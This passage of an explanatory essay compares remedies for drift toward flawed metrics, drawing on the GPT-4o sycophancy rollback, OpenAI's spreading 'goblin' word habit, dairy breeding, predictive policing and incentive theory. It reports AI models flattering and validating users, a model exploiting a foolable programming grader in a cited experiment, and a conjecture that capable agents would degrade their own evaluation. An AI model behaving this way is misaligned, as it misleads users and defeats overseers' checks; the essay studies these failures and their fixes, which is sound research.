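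Starting again also discards useful learning. *RLoop* (2025) proposes a compromise for models trained on problems with checkable answers. In its experiments, the training reward rose for more than 700 steps, but performance on unfamiliar problems stalled or fell from about step 140. The method collects solutions from many stages of a run, uses them to produce a consolidated policy, and starts the next round from that policy. This lets it draw on variety that the run's final policy has lost.

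Some researchers use "reset" for a much weaker measure, which keeps the current policy and makes it the new anchor for the KL penalty. This does not undo earlier drift. Ackermann and colleagues found that it worked better than gradually weakening a penalty with a fixed anchor. They think it helps by keeping the policy near a region where the reward model works well.

### The rollback of GPT-4o

A rollback replaces a deployed system with an earlier version, without retraining. OpenAI used one in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

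According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives, and says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

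The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before the release, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. No test before release measured sycophancy. The company decided to trust the positive results, so the testers were an outside check that could not block the release. OpenAI's published specification for its models discourages sycophancy, so the true objective was clear. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed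 from the ones the company wanted.

OpenAI could roll back the update within days because it had a recent version that behaved better. The rollback did not correct the evaluator, and it also removed the update's other intended improvements, such as fresher data. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and was still testing fixes, although users already had the old model back. The old model may also have been sycophantic, since staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let testers' judgments block a release even when the metrics look good.

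### The spread of creature words

A rollback is less useful if the earlier versions have the same fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces such a fault through several models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175 percent more and "gremlin" 52 percent more, mostly in odd metaphors. OpenAI noticed the increase but did not find it especially alarming.

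Staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. Responses with this personality made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. On average, they therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

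OpenAI then compared answers that used creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, though this figure does not measure how strong the preference was. The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

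OpenAI thinks the habit first transferred from the Nerdy setting to others and then grew through reused data. Developers often reuse answers from one stage of training as examples in a later stage. If some of those answers contain goblins, the model learns to mention goblins by imitation, even in a stage where no reward favours them. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also found unusual numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It does not report how much of the spread came from reused data and how much directly from the reward.

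In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creatures appeared less often in GPT-5.4's responses. Retiring it could not eliminate the mentions, because a third of them had come from responses that didn't use that personality. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Creatures appeared more often in GPT-5.5's responses than in GPT-5.4's, even though GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality.

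For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model not to mention goblins or several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on April 28, a day before OpenAI explained it. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins freely again.

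Going back to GPT-5.4 would have meant giving up a newer model for one that also had the habit. Retraining GPT-5.5 would have been an expensive way to remove a few silly metaphors. A developer who found a more harmful habit at the same stage would face a much harder choice. OpenAI's account contains no measurements from a model trained entirely after the fixes, so it does not show that the fixes were enough. The habit was also unusually easy to trace because anyone can count the word "goblin", whereas a growing reluctance to disagree with users would be much harder to measure.

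### Keeping a habit where it was learned

OpenAI's account leaves open why a reward for one personality affected the others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblin habit in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, training each model under one system prompt and testing it under others. They measured narrowness as the percentage of answers that show the habit under the training prompt, minus the average percentage under other prompts. A narrowness near zero means the habit has become about as common under other prompts as under the training prompt.

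Across 120 models trained with four habits and 15 prompts, habits spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. Narrowness, the degree to which a habit stays confined to its training prompt, had a correlation with distance from the default state of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger. Habits therefore spread easily from a bland prompt, such as one that tells the model to be a helpful assistant, while a distinctive prompt tends to confine them. For example, the goblin habit had a narrowness of 61.9 points when learned under a playful mentor's prompt, so most of it stayed under that prompt. This makes the habit's spread from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality more puzzling.

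Earlier training may be part of the answer. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt and then taught it again under another prompt, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. This is unsurprising, since the first stage had already taught the habit for general use. It is more informative that the same first stage also lowered the narrowness of sycophancy, a different habit learned later under a specific prompt, from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so their habits may spread more easily than those of a model trained once. However, the size of the effect varied between habits, and nobody has tested this explanation on OpenAI's models.

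Reused data can also protect against the spread. Zhao and colleagues collected answers that the original model gave without a system prompt and mixed them into the training data. Under prompts not used in training, the smaller model's rate of goblin mentions was 4.0 percent with these answers and 39.4 percent without them. Under the training prompt, the rate was still 62.7 percent.

They then tried a similar idea in reinforcement learning, on programming tasks with a grader the model could fool. A KL penalty kept the model's behaviour without a system prompt close to the original, while the model trained under a different prompt. The table gives results under the training prompt.

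| Training method | Correct solutions | Answers that exploited the grader |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Penalty without the training prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Both penalties almost eliminated the exploit, but the ordinary one seems to have reduced the improvement more. The differences in accuracy are uncertain because results varied by several points between runs. The experiment also covered only one small model and one exploit. Because the penalty was in place from the start, it prevented the exploit, and the experiment didn't test whether it could reverse one the model had already learned. If the original model already used the exploit, the same penalty would help preserve it.

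## Two records from outside language models: dairy breeding and police patrols

In dairy breeding, the evaluator is the index that ranks the animals, and each new generation is an update. For decades, US breeders selected mainly for milk, while the fertility of Holsteins, the country's main dairy breed, declined. They later added fertility to the index, so the record covers both a drift and an attempt to correct it.

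Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019), in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, report that annual milk yield per cow rose 79 percent between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. By 2004, cows also took about 30 days longer to conceive. Each year of breeding added less than a day on average, which would have been hard to notice from one generation to the next.

An experiment at the University of Minnesota links the two trends. Since 1964, the university has kept one line of Holsteins without any selection and another selected for milk, under the same management. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected line but followed the national trends in the selected line. Changes in feed or housing would have affected both lines, so selection is the likely cause of the difference.

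It is less certain how much of the national decline selection caused. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which runs the US genetic evaluations, reports that the time from calving to the next pregnancy grew by 37 days between 1960 and 2000, and attributes about 75 percent of this to selection for yield. Virginia Cooperative Extension (2006) says genetics caused half of a 9-point fall in the pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period.

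### The breeder's equation

The breeder's equation predicts how much one generation of selection changes a trait:

R = h²S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, and R is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between animals that comes from genes they pass on. *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) gives a heritability of 0.30 for milk yield. At that heritability, if the parents yield 1,000 kg more than average, their offspring should yield about 300 kg more.

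Selection for one trait also changes others that share genes with it. The expected change in fertility is

r × (σ_F / σ_M) × R

where r is the genetic correlation between milk and fertility, and σ_F and σ_M are the genetic standard deviations of fertility and milk. VanRaden and Seykora put r at −0.35. With their standard deviations, a gain of 300 kg of milk lowers the pregnancy rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

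Even such a small loss is hard to reverse by selecting cows on their own fertility. Pregnancy rate has a heritability of only 0.04, according to the same document, so breeders would need parents with a pregnancy rate about 10 points above average to regain 0.4 points in one generation.

According to Virginia Cooperative Extension, genetic improvement added more than 7,000 pounds of milk per lactation (about 3,200 kg) between cows born in 1960 and those born in 2003. The formula predicts that this gain would lower the pregnancy rate by about 4 points, close to half of the 9-point decline. This estimate is rough because genetic correlations can change over 40 years, but it shows that many small losses can add up to a large one.

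The record shows harm to an omitted trait, but it doesn't prove that total profit fell. VanRaden and Seykora value one point of pregnancy rate at $17 over a cow's lifetime, so losing 4.5 points costs about $77. The $17 excludes the cost of infertile cows leaving the herd early, which the index counts under longevity. An extra 16 pounds of milk protein per lactation would offset the $77, and they expected selection to add 78 pounds in a decade.

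### Adding fertility to the index

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published its first national index in 1971. In 1994 it introduced Net Merit, an index of expected lifetime profit that included longevity. Including longevity helped fertility indirectly, because VanRaden and Seykora put the genetic correlation between the two at 0.59. In August 2003, USDA added the pregnancy rate itself, giving it 7 percent of the total weight.

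The new index ranked bulls much like the old one; VanRaden and Seykora report a correlation of 0.98. Yet the expected genetic trend in fertility changed from about zero to a gain of one point per decade, with Virginia Cooperative Extension (2003) expecting an average Holstein's pregnancy rate to rise from about 20 to 21 percent in that time. A minor correction can therefore change the direction of a trend, but recovering 4.5 points at that rate would take about 45 years.

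Estimates of when the genetic decline stopped differ by more than a decade. VanRaden and Seykora wrote in 2003 that it had stopped in 1995, crediting the inclusion of longevity and an adjustment to milk records. Guinan (2021), in *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle*, found that it continued among bulls born up to 2008 and cows born up to 2010. Among animals born later, the trend was flat for cows and improved slightly for bulls.

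Guinan also notes that a new trait in the index often takes about six years to affect the genetic trend. The 2003 change should therefore have become visible around 2009. Genomic testing, which predicts an animal's genetic merit from its DNA, entered the official Holstein evaluations in January of that year, so the timing of the trend alone can't separate the effects of the two changes.

However, the index determines which combination of traits breeders select for, while genomic testing mainly speeds up selection, because breeders no longer have to wait for a bull's daughters to produce milk. According to Guinan, the average age of the fathers of new Holstein bulls fell from 7.1 to 2.2 years. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that annual genetic gains rose by 50 to 100 percent for milk traits and three-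 to fourfold for traits with low heritability.

In the one-number model, the new index would correspond to moving the evaluator's target, and genomic testing would correspond to taking larger steps. If genomic testing had arrived when breeders selected almost entirely for milk, it would probably have made fertility decline faster. The two changes aren't fully separate, because genomic testing improves predictions most for traits such as fertility and so gives them more influence on the rankings. Isolating the effect of genomic testing would require a herd bred with it on the old index, and none of these studies has one.

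Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline* reports that the average number of inseminations per conception fell from 2.5 in 2010 to 2.0 in 2020, and credits both genetics and farm changes such as better breeding programmes and housing. The recovery in fertility therefore can't be attributed to the index alone.

### An error in the measurement of fertility

The fertility evaluation also had a systematic error. It assumed that every herd starts breeding its cows 50 days after calving, although farms now choose different waiting periods. If two cows each conceive 40 days after their herds start breeding, but one herd starts on day 50 and the other on day 80, the old calculation would treat the second cow as less fertile because her farmer started breeding later.

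McWhorter (2025), in *Modern Herds, Modern Hurdles*, describes another problem. A young bull's most fertile daughters tend to calve first, so his earliest records made him look better than he was. His rating then fell as records from his other daughters arrived.

CDCB corrected both problems in August 2026. It now uses each herd's actual waiting period and waits until about 36 months after a cow's birth to use her records. In CDCB's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026), genetic trends that had looked flat or falling now rise. The trends changed because the old model had attributed some effects of management to genetics. CDCB's *August 2026 Evaluations Review* (2026) reports that the average rating of Holstein bulls in use rose by 1.22 points between April and August, which is more than USDA had expected from ten years of selection.

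Older estimates of the genetic decline are therefore doubtful. Guinan's figures for cows show a fall of about 15 points between 1975 and 2010, while Virginia Cooperative Extension reports a much smaller fall of 9 points in the observed pregnancy rate. The Minnesota experiment is better evidence that selection reduced fertility, because its two lines were managed the same way.

The 2026 correction changed bulls' rankings for pregnancy rate, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.83 between the old and new rankings, but the correlations for the overall profit indexes were above 0.99. Correcting one part of an evaluator has little effect on selection if that part has little weight, and pregnancy rate now has only 2.1 percent of the weight in Net Merit, according to CDCB's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026).

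### Patrols that produce their own evidence

A cow's fertility can affect farm records even if no breeding index includes it. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to assign patrols, and those patrols then produce many of the new records. The patrol assignments can therefore distort the data the software uses.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models patrol decisions with an urn of coloured balls. The urn might start with 60 red balls for neighbourhood A and 40 black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day, someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the only patrol to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour is added to the urn.

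Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent in B. Ensign and colleagues assume patrols should be proportional to crime, so B should get 52.4 percent of them. The table shows the expected results of 100 patrols at the starting proportions. Its last two rows apply the correction Ensign and colleagues propose.

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| True crime rate per patrol | 10% | 11% |
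| Patrols | 60 | 40 |
| Crimes discovered | 6 | 4.4 |
| Share of records kept after correction | 40% | 60% |
| Records kept | 2.4 | 2.64 |

Without the correction, A produces more records than B despite having less crime, and those records seem to justify its larger share of patrols. Ensign and colleagues show that if the two crime rates were equal, the urn would settle at a random split rather than tend toward an even one. The distribution of that split depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely.

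If the rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with more crime. In the example, A keeps its undeserved lead for about 65,000 patrols on the average path. After about 180,000, the urn passes the correct allocation and continues toward sending every patrol to B. Adding a tenth of a ball per crime, instead of a whole one, would slow the process without changing where it ends.

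Whether sending every patrol to B is an error depends on the true objective. It discovers 11 crimes per 100 patrols, compared with about 10.5 for the proportional allocation, so a police force that wanted only to discover as many crimes as possible would prefer the runaway result.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using historical crime records and estimates of drug use. A proportional allocation would have sent 56.7 percent of patrols to the first area, but the urn eventually sent all of them there. This took at most 1,000 simulated days, far fewer than in the example above. The crime rates differed more than in that example, and old records gradually disappeared, which kept the urn sensitive to new ones.

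Crimes that residents report don't depend on where patrols go, so they limit the runaway feedback. When reported and discovered crimes had equal weight, the Oakland allocation was still wrong, but much less so. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula that gives the first area about 60 percent of patrols. This assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate everywhere.

### Reweighting the records

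The correction keeps a smaller share of the records from places that get more patrols. Each discovered crime adds a ball to the urn only if a second ball drawn from the urn differs in colour from the first. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, this keeps 40 percent of A's records and 60 percent of B's. The expected additions are then 2.4 for A and 2.64 for B, which are in the same ratio as the true crime rates.

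A more familiar version from survey statistics keeps every record but divides its weight by the chance of a patrol. A's crimes then come to 6 / 0.6 = 10, and B's to 4.4 / 0.4 = 11.

The corrected urn still contains its original balls, so it doesn't recover at once. In the example, A's share falls to 50 percent after about 8,000 patrols, compared with 65,000 without the correction. It then approaches the correct 47.6 percent. Discarding the old records would speed this up, as it does when a reward model has learned from biased labels.

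Ensign and colleagues applied the same filter to the data for PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the program's allocations without the filter varied wildly and did not settle at the correct proportions. With the filter, they were still noisy but varied around the correct proportions.

No real patrols followed these allocations, so the study shows how a runaway can happen but is not evidence that one happened in Oakland. It also assumes that officers discover crimes at the true rate wherever they go. If they searched people more aggressively in one neighbourhood, they would record more crime there per patrol, and reweighting would preserve that error because it corrects only for how often police patrol each neighbourhood.

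### Omitted traits and missing records

Fertility was easier to add to the breeding index because, as McWhorter notes, usable data for the pregnancy rate go back to 1960, more than 40 years before the official evaluation began. USDA could examine decades of past fertility. A police force that stops patrolling a neighbourhood has no comparable record of the crimes its officers would have discovered there.

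Slow change gave breeders time to act only if someone was measuring fertility. VanRaden and Seykora note that Sweden began selecting for it in 1975, 28 years before the US index included it. In the policing example, time alone doesn't help, because each new batch of records appears to confirm the existing patrol allocation.

The size of the dairy drift doesn't apply to other systems because it depends on the genetic correlation between milk and fertility. If that correlation had been positive, selection for milk would have improved fertility even if no one measured it. A language model can also change far more in a week of training than a herd does in a generation, which leaves less time to notice that the metric omits a goal.

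The policing problem arises wherever a system's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Ensign and colleagues mention hiring and lending, where an employer sees only the performance of people it hired, and a lender sees only the repayments on loans it approved. Iterated RLHF and training on a model's outputs have a similar problem.

Reweighting can't recover evidence about choices the system never makes. If A gets 1 percent of patrols, 1,000 patrols would discover about one crime there, and the correction would depend heavily on that one record. If A got no patrols, there would be no records from it to reweight. Sending some patrols to neighbourhoods at random would avoid this, but some of them would go where officers expect to find less crime.

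## A worked comparison of limiting updates and correcting the metric

US dairy breeders who worried about fertility could have selected less strongly for milk, but they changed the index instead. Similarly, a firm with a distorted measure of its employees' performance can tie less pay to the measure or look for a better one. Economists have a standard model of this problem that includes both remedies in one calculation.

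*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced its model with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. The economist George Baker studied a related distortion in 1992, and his *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) described every performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Risk matters because employees dislike uncertain pay. This doesn't apply to a training algorithm, so the calculation here needs only distortion.

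### The angle between a measure and its goal

This version follows *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001). An agent divides its effort among several tasks, and the vector a lists the effort on each. The vector f lists how much a unit of effort on each task adds to true value, and g lists how much it adds to the measure. True value is then f·a, and measured performance is g·a. Effort costs the agent |a|²/2, and the agent earns b for each unit of measured performance, so b is the strength of the incentive.

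The agent raises its effort on each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives

a = bg

The designer's choice of b therefore sets the amount of effort, while the measure alone sets its direction. If θ is the angle between f and g, the net value is

f·a − |a|²/2 = b|f||g| cos θ − b²|g|²/2

This is largest when

b = (|f|/|g|) cos θ

and it then equals cos²θ × |f|²/2. A perfect measure would yield |f|²/2, so cos²θ is the share of the attainable value that the best-chosen strength secures. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, uses this share as an index of how well a measure fits its goal.

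Suppose the teachers' four aims matter equally and the test covers only basic skills. Then f is (1, 1, 1, 1), and a measure of the same length is (2, 0, 0, 0), at an angle of 60 degrees to f. At full strength (b = 1), a teacher puts 2 units of effort into basic skills, which adds 2 to true value and costs 2, for a net value of zero. At half strength, which is the best limit, the teacher puts in 1 unit, which adds 1 and costs 0.5, for a net value of 0.5. The ideal is 1 unit of effort on each aim, with a net value of 2, so the best limit achieves only 25 percent of the ideal net value.

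More generally, if a measure gives equal weight to K of N equally important aims and no weight to the rest, cos²θ is K/N. The table assumes that f and g have the same length.

| Angle | Aims covered (of 4) | Best strength | Value at best strength | Value at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 3 | 0.87 | 75% | 73% |
| 45° | 2 | 0.71 | 50% | 41% |
| 60° | 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 0% |
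| 75° | – | 0.26 | 7% | −48% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.00 | 0% | −100% |

With a measure at 60 degrees, a designer can gain 25 points by choosing the best limit. Leaving the strength at 1 and reducing the angle to 51 degrees gains as much, and reducing it to 30 degrees gains 73 points. At 30 degrees, choosing the best strength adds only 2 more points. The limit is most useful when the measure is poor, where it mainly prevents losses.

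Beyond 90 degrees, any positive incentive does harm, and the best choice is not to optimise at all. Gibbons gives Sears as an example that may have come close to this. Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits from repairs customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones. Sears abolished the commissions in 1992.

### Why the anchor could be perfect in one dimension

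In the one-number model, an anchor of the right weight brought the system exactly to the true optimum. The formula for the best strength shows why. Gibbons separates this formula into scaling, |f|/|g|, and alignment, cos θ, and a limit can correct any error in scaling but none in alignment.

The net value can also be written as |f|²/2 − |a − f|²/2, so maximising it means minimising half the squared distance between a and the ideal f. This is the true loss in the one-number model, where a is the system's movement from its start. The true optimum is 10 units from the start at −10, and the evaluator's target is 15 units away in the same direction. The angle is therefore zero, and the error is entirely one of scale. The best strength is 10/15, or 2/3. An anchor of weight β lets the system cover 1/(1 + β) of the distance to the target, so a weight of 0.5 gives this strength.

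When a strategy consists of many numbers, the evaluator can be wrong in many directions. The evaluator's target will rarely lie on the straight line from the starting strategy through the true optimum, so a designer can't expect a limit on updates to work perfectly.

### An error of unknown direction

Even in one dimension, the perfect anchor depended on knowing that the target was too high. Now suppose the evaluator's target is equally likely to be 5 or −5, and the system again starts at −10. Without an anchor, it settles 5 units from the optimum either way, with a true loss of 12.5. With an anchor of weight β, the expected loss is

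(25 + 100β²) / (2(1 + β)²)

The best weight is 0.25, which lowers the expected loss only to 10. Any weight above 0.67 is worse than no anchor. If the designer could halve the error instead, the loss would be about 3.1 in both cases.

The average loss of 10 also combines two very different outcomes. If the target is 5, the anchored system stops at 2, with a loss of 2. If the target is −5, it stops at −6, with a loss of 18, because the anchor holds it back when it would stop too soon even without one. A designer who cared only about the worse of these two cases would use no anchor.

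This is the same calculation as the one with angles, because an error that is equally likely to help or hinder acts, on average, like an error at right angles to the useful direction. For example, a strategy of two numbers might start 10 units from the true optimum, with an evaluator whose target lies 5 units to the side of that optimum. The angle between the directions to these two points is about 27 degrees and cos²θ is 0.8, so the best limit removes 80 percent of the starting loss of 50 and leaves 10.

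### The quality of the starting behaviour

The distance from the start to the true optimum changes the comparison considerably. The table gives the expected loss when the target is equally likely to be 5 or −5, with the best anchor weight for each start.

| Start | Loss at start | Neither remedy | Best anchor | Error halved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
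| −5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| −2 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

A system that starts at −2 ends up worse than it began even when the metric's error is halved, but it improves slightly with an anchor. Anchoring beats halving the error whenever the system starts within about 2.9 units of the optimum. Limiting updates is therefore better than correcting the metric for a system that already works well, but worse for one that starts far from the optimum.

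Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages the software of an electricity grid. Its starting point is good, because if the agent does nothing, the grid runs as well as it does under human management. A tight limit on updates would therefore give up only the improvement the agent could have made over human management.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best strength for an incentive can be zero, even when the measure is accurate, if the agent already behaves well without one. In their example, a homeowner hires a building contractor who is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and will divide that work as the homeowner prefers. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful and helpful, and the job is worthless without that care. A bonus for finishing on time would draw all the contractor's attention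 to speed, so a fixed fee is best.

Choosing a suitable agent can also offset a distorted measure. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), a firm wants both profit and social impact but measures impact poorly. A manager who already favours impact can safely receive stronger incentives for profit, because the two biases counteract each other. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) also proposes managerial selection, and warns that stronger incentives on the poorly measured goal would only increase gaming. By the same logic, a starting policy that leans toward what the metric omits could be optimised more strongly than a neutral one, though its designers would have to know what those omissions are.

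### Knowledge, cost and time

A correction that shifts the target by 2.5 in the wrong direction raises the loss to 28.1. For a shift of this size to be better than doing nothing, the evidence about the direction must be right more than 62.5 percent of the time. To be better than the anchor of weight 0.25, which needs no such evidence, it must be right more than 72.5 percent of the time. A smaller shift needs less certainty but gains less.

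Past performance records may not reveal the direction. Gibbons notes that a division's earnings and the firm's stock price can move together because the business cycle affects both, even though rewarding earnings alone would encourage managers to neglect the long run. A measure is useful if it induces valuable actions, which correlation in past data doesn't guarantee.

AI developers may have an advantage here because they can inspect their evaluator. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose comparing how strongly a reward model responds to each quality of an answer with how much that quality matters. If the reward model overvalues pleasing the user relative to accuracy, for example, the comparison predicts flattery before deployment. Developers still have to estimate how much each quality matters, perhaps by asking experts or users, and errors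 in those estimates would carry over to the prediction.

Correcting the metric may also take more work as a system gains tools. Wang and Huang assume that each added tool creates new qualities to check, both alone and in combination with other tools. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that could check five qualities per tool would cover at most 91 percent of them with ten tools and at most 10 percent with 100. To keep coverage from falling toward zero, the team would have to increase the number of checks roughly with the square of the number of tools. But this count treats every interaction as a separate quality, and many interactions may hardly matter.

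A correction that takes a lot of resources can still be worthwhile if the system stays in use long enough. In the one-number model, once the system has settled, halving the error gives about 6.9 less loss per step than using the best anchor. If the resources needed for the correction were equivalent to 1,000 units of loss, the correction would become the better choice after about 145 steps, so the anchor would be better for a system that will run for only 50.

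These sums assume that the harm ends when the drift does. Suppose instead that the harm becomes permanent if x ever rises above 4, and the target is 5. Without a limit, the system passes 4 at step 26, and any correction after that is too late. A cap of 0.2 per step delays this to step 72, whereas the anchored system stops at 2. If the harm is irreversible and it is unknown how long the correction will take, a distance limit should be in place first.

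### A looser limit for a better metric

The designer doesn't have to choose only one remedy. For an error of unknown direction, the best anchor weight is

β = (size of the error / distance from the start to the true optimum)²

Halving the error therefore divides the best weight by four, from 0.25 to about 0.06 for a start of −10. Keeping a limit that suited the old metric can lose much of the benefit of a new one. If the designer halved the error but kept the old weight, the expected loss would be 4.0, which is worse than having no anchor.

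Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly predict that employers will restrict employees' outside activities most severely when they can't measure the work well, so a salesperson on commission should have more freedom than an official on a fixed salary. Their theory also explains why contracts for commercial buildings often reward timely completion while those for home remodelling rarely do, since commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily.

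In *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues surveyed managers at car dealerships and found that firms seem to combine the remedies. The firms tied the largest bonus to the best available measure, and the weight of that bonus depended on how much the measure distorted effort or could be manipulated. Additional bonuses and supervisors' judgments appeared to compensate for the measure's weaknesses. The survey does not show whether these pay designs raised the firms' value.

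Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence from language models in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They retrained a reward model to give lower scores to the answers that best-of-n selection would pick using its scores, while still requiring it to fit the human comparisons. On a summarisation task, the selected summaries then beat human-written ones 39.2 percent of the time, up from 32.0 percent. A policy trained on the new reward model without a KL penalty moved far from its starting point and still performed well. But the method can't remove a bias shared by the people who made the comparisons.

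A limit can also depend on where the metric is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) models the region where the reward model's predictions are valid and discourages the policy from leaving it. This prevented overoptimisation at larger KL distances than an ordinary KL penalty could. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, and its method reached a higher peak of true reward than any KL penalty in the comparison. These methods change the direction of movement as well as its length, so the cos²θ ceiling for a uniform limit doesn't apply to them.

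### Angles that change and agents that respond

The calculation treats the angle as fixed, but it can change as the system moves. In Gans's example with three outputs, the angle starts below 90 degrees and later rises above it, so an estimate from the starting policy would be too optimistic.

The angle can also mislead when effort on one task makes another easier or harder. Budde gives an example with an angle of 45 degrees, which implies that the best strength secures 50 percent of the attainable value. The share is 75 percent if effort on one task makes the other easier, and would be only 25 percent if it made the other harder to the same degree. The qualities of a language model's answers can interact too, since a longer answer may be easier to make thorough but harder to make clear.

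Strategic behaviour is harder to include. Gibbs and colleagues point out that employees often learn something after the firm has set their bonuses and can use it to raise the measure without raising value, so the designer can't calculate the distortion in advance. They suggest that a supervisor who later sees what happened can adjust the reward, and that employees who expect this are less likely to manipulate the measure.

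Truong and colleagues prove that if a benchmark's owner doesn't know all the tasks that matter, no published, fixed set of test tasks can guarantee the best outcome. If the owner instead draws one task at random and keeps it secret until the developer has chosen a model, the developer does best by preparing for every task that might appear. These can include important tasks the owner has never thought of, as long as the developer believes they could be on the test. But a score from a single task is very noisy, and using more tasks reveals more to the developer.

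Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would go further and degrade the evaluation itself. The agent's actions would then change g, so the designer could no longer treat the angle or the strength of the incentive as fixed.
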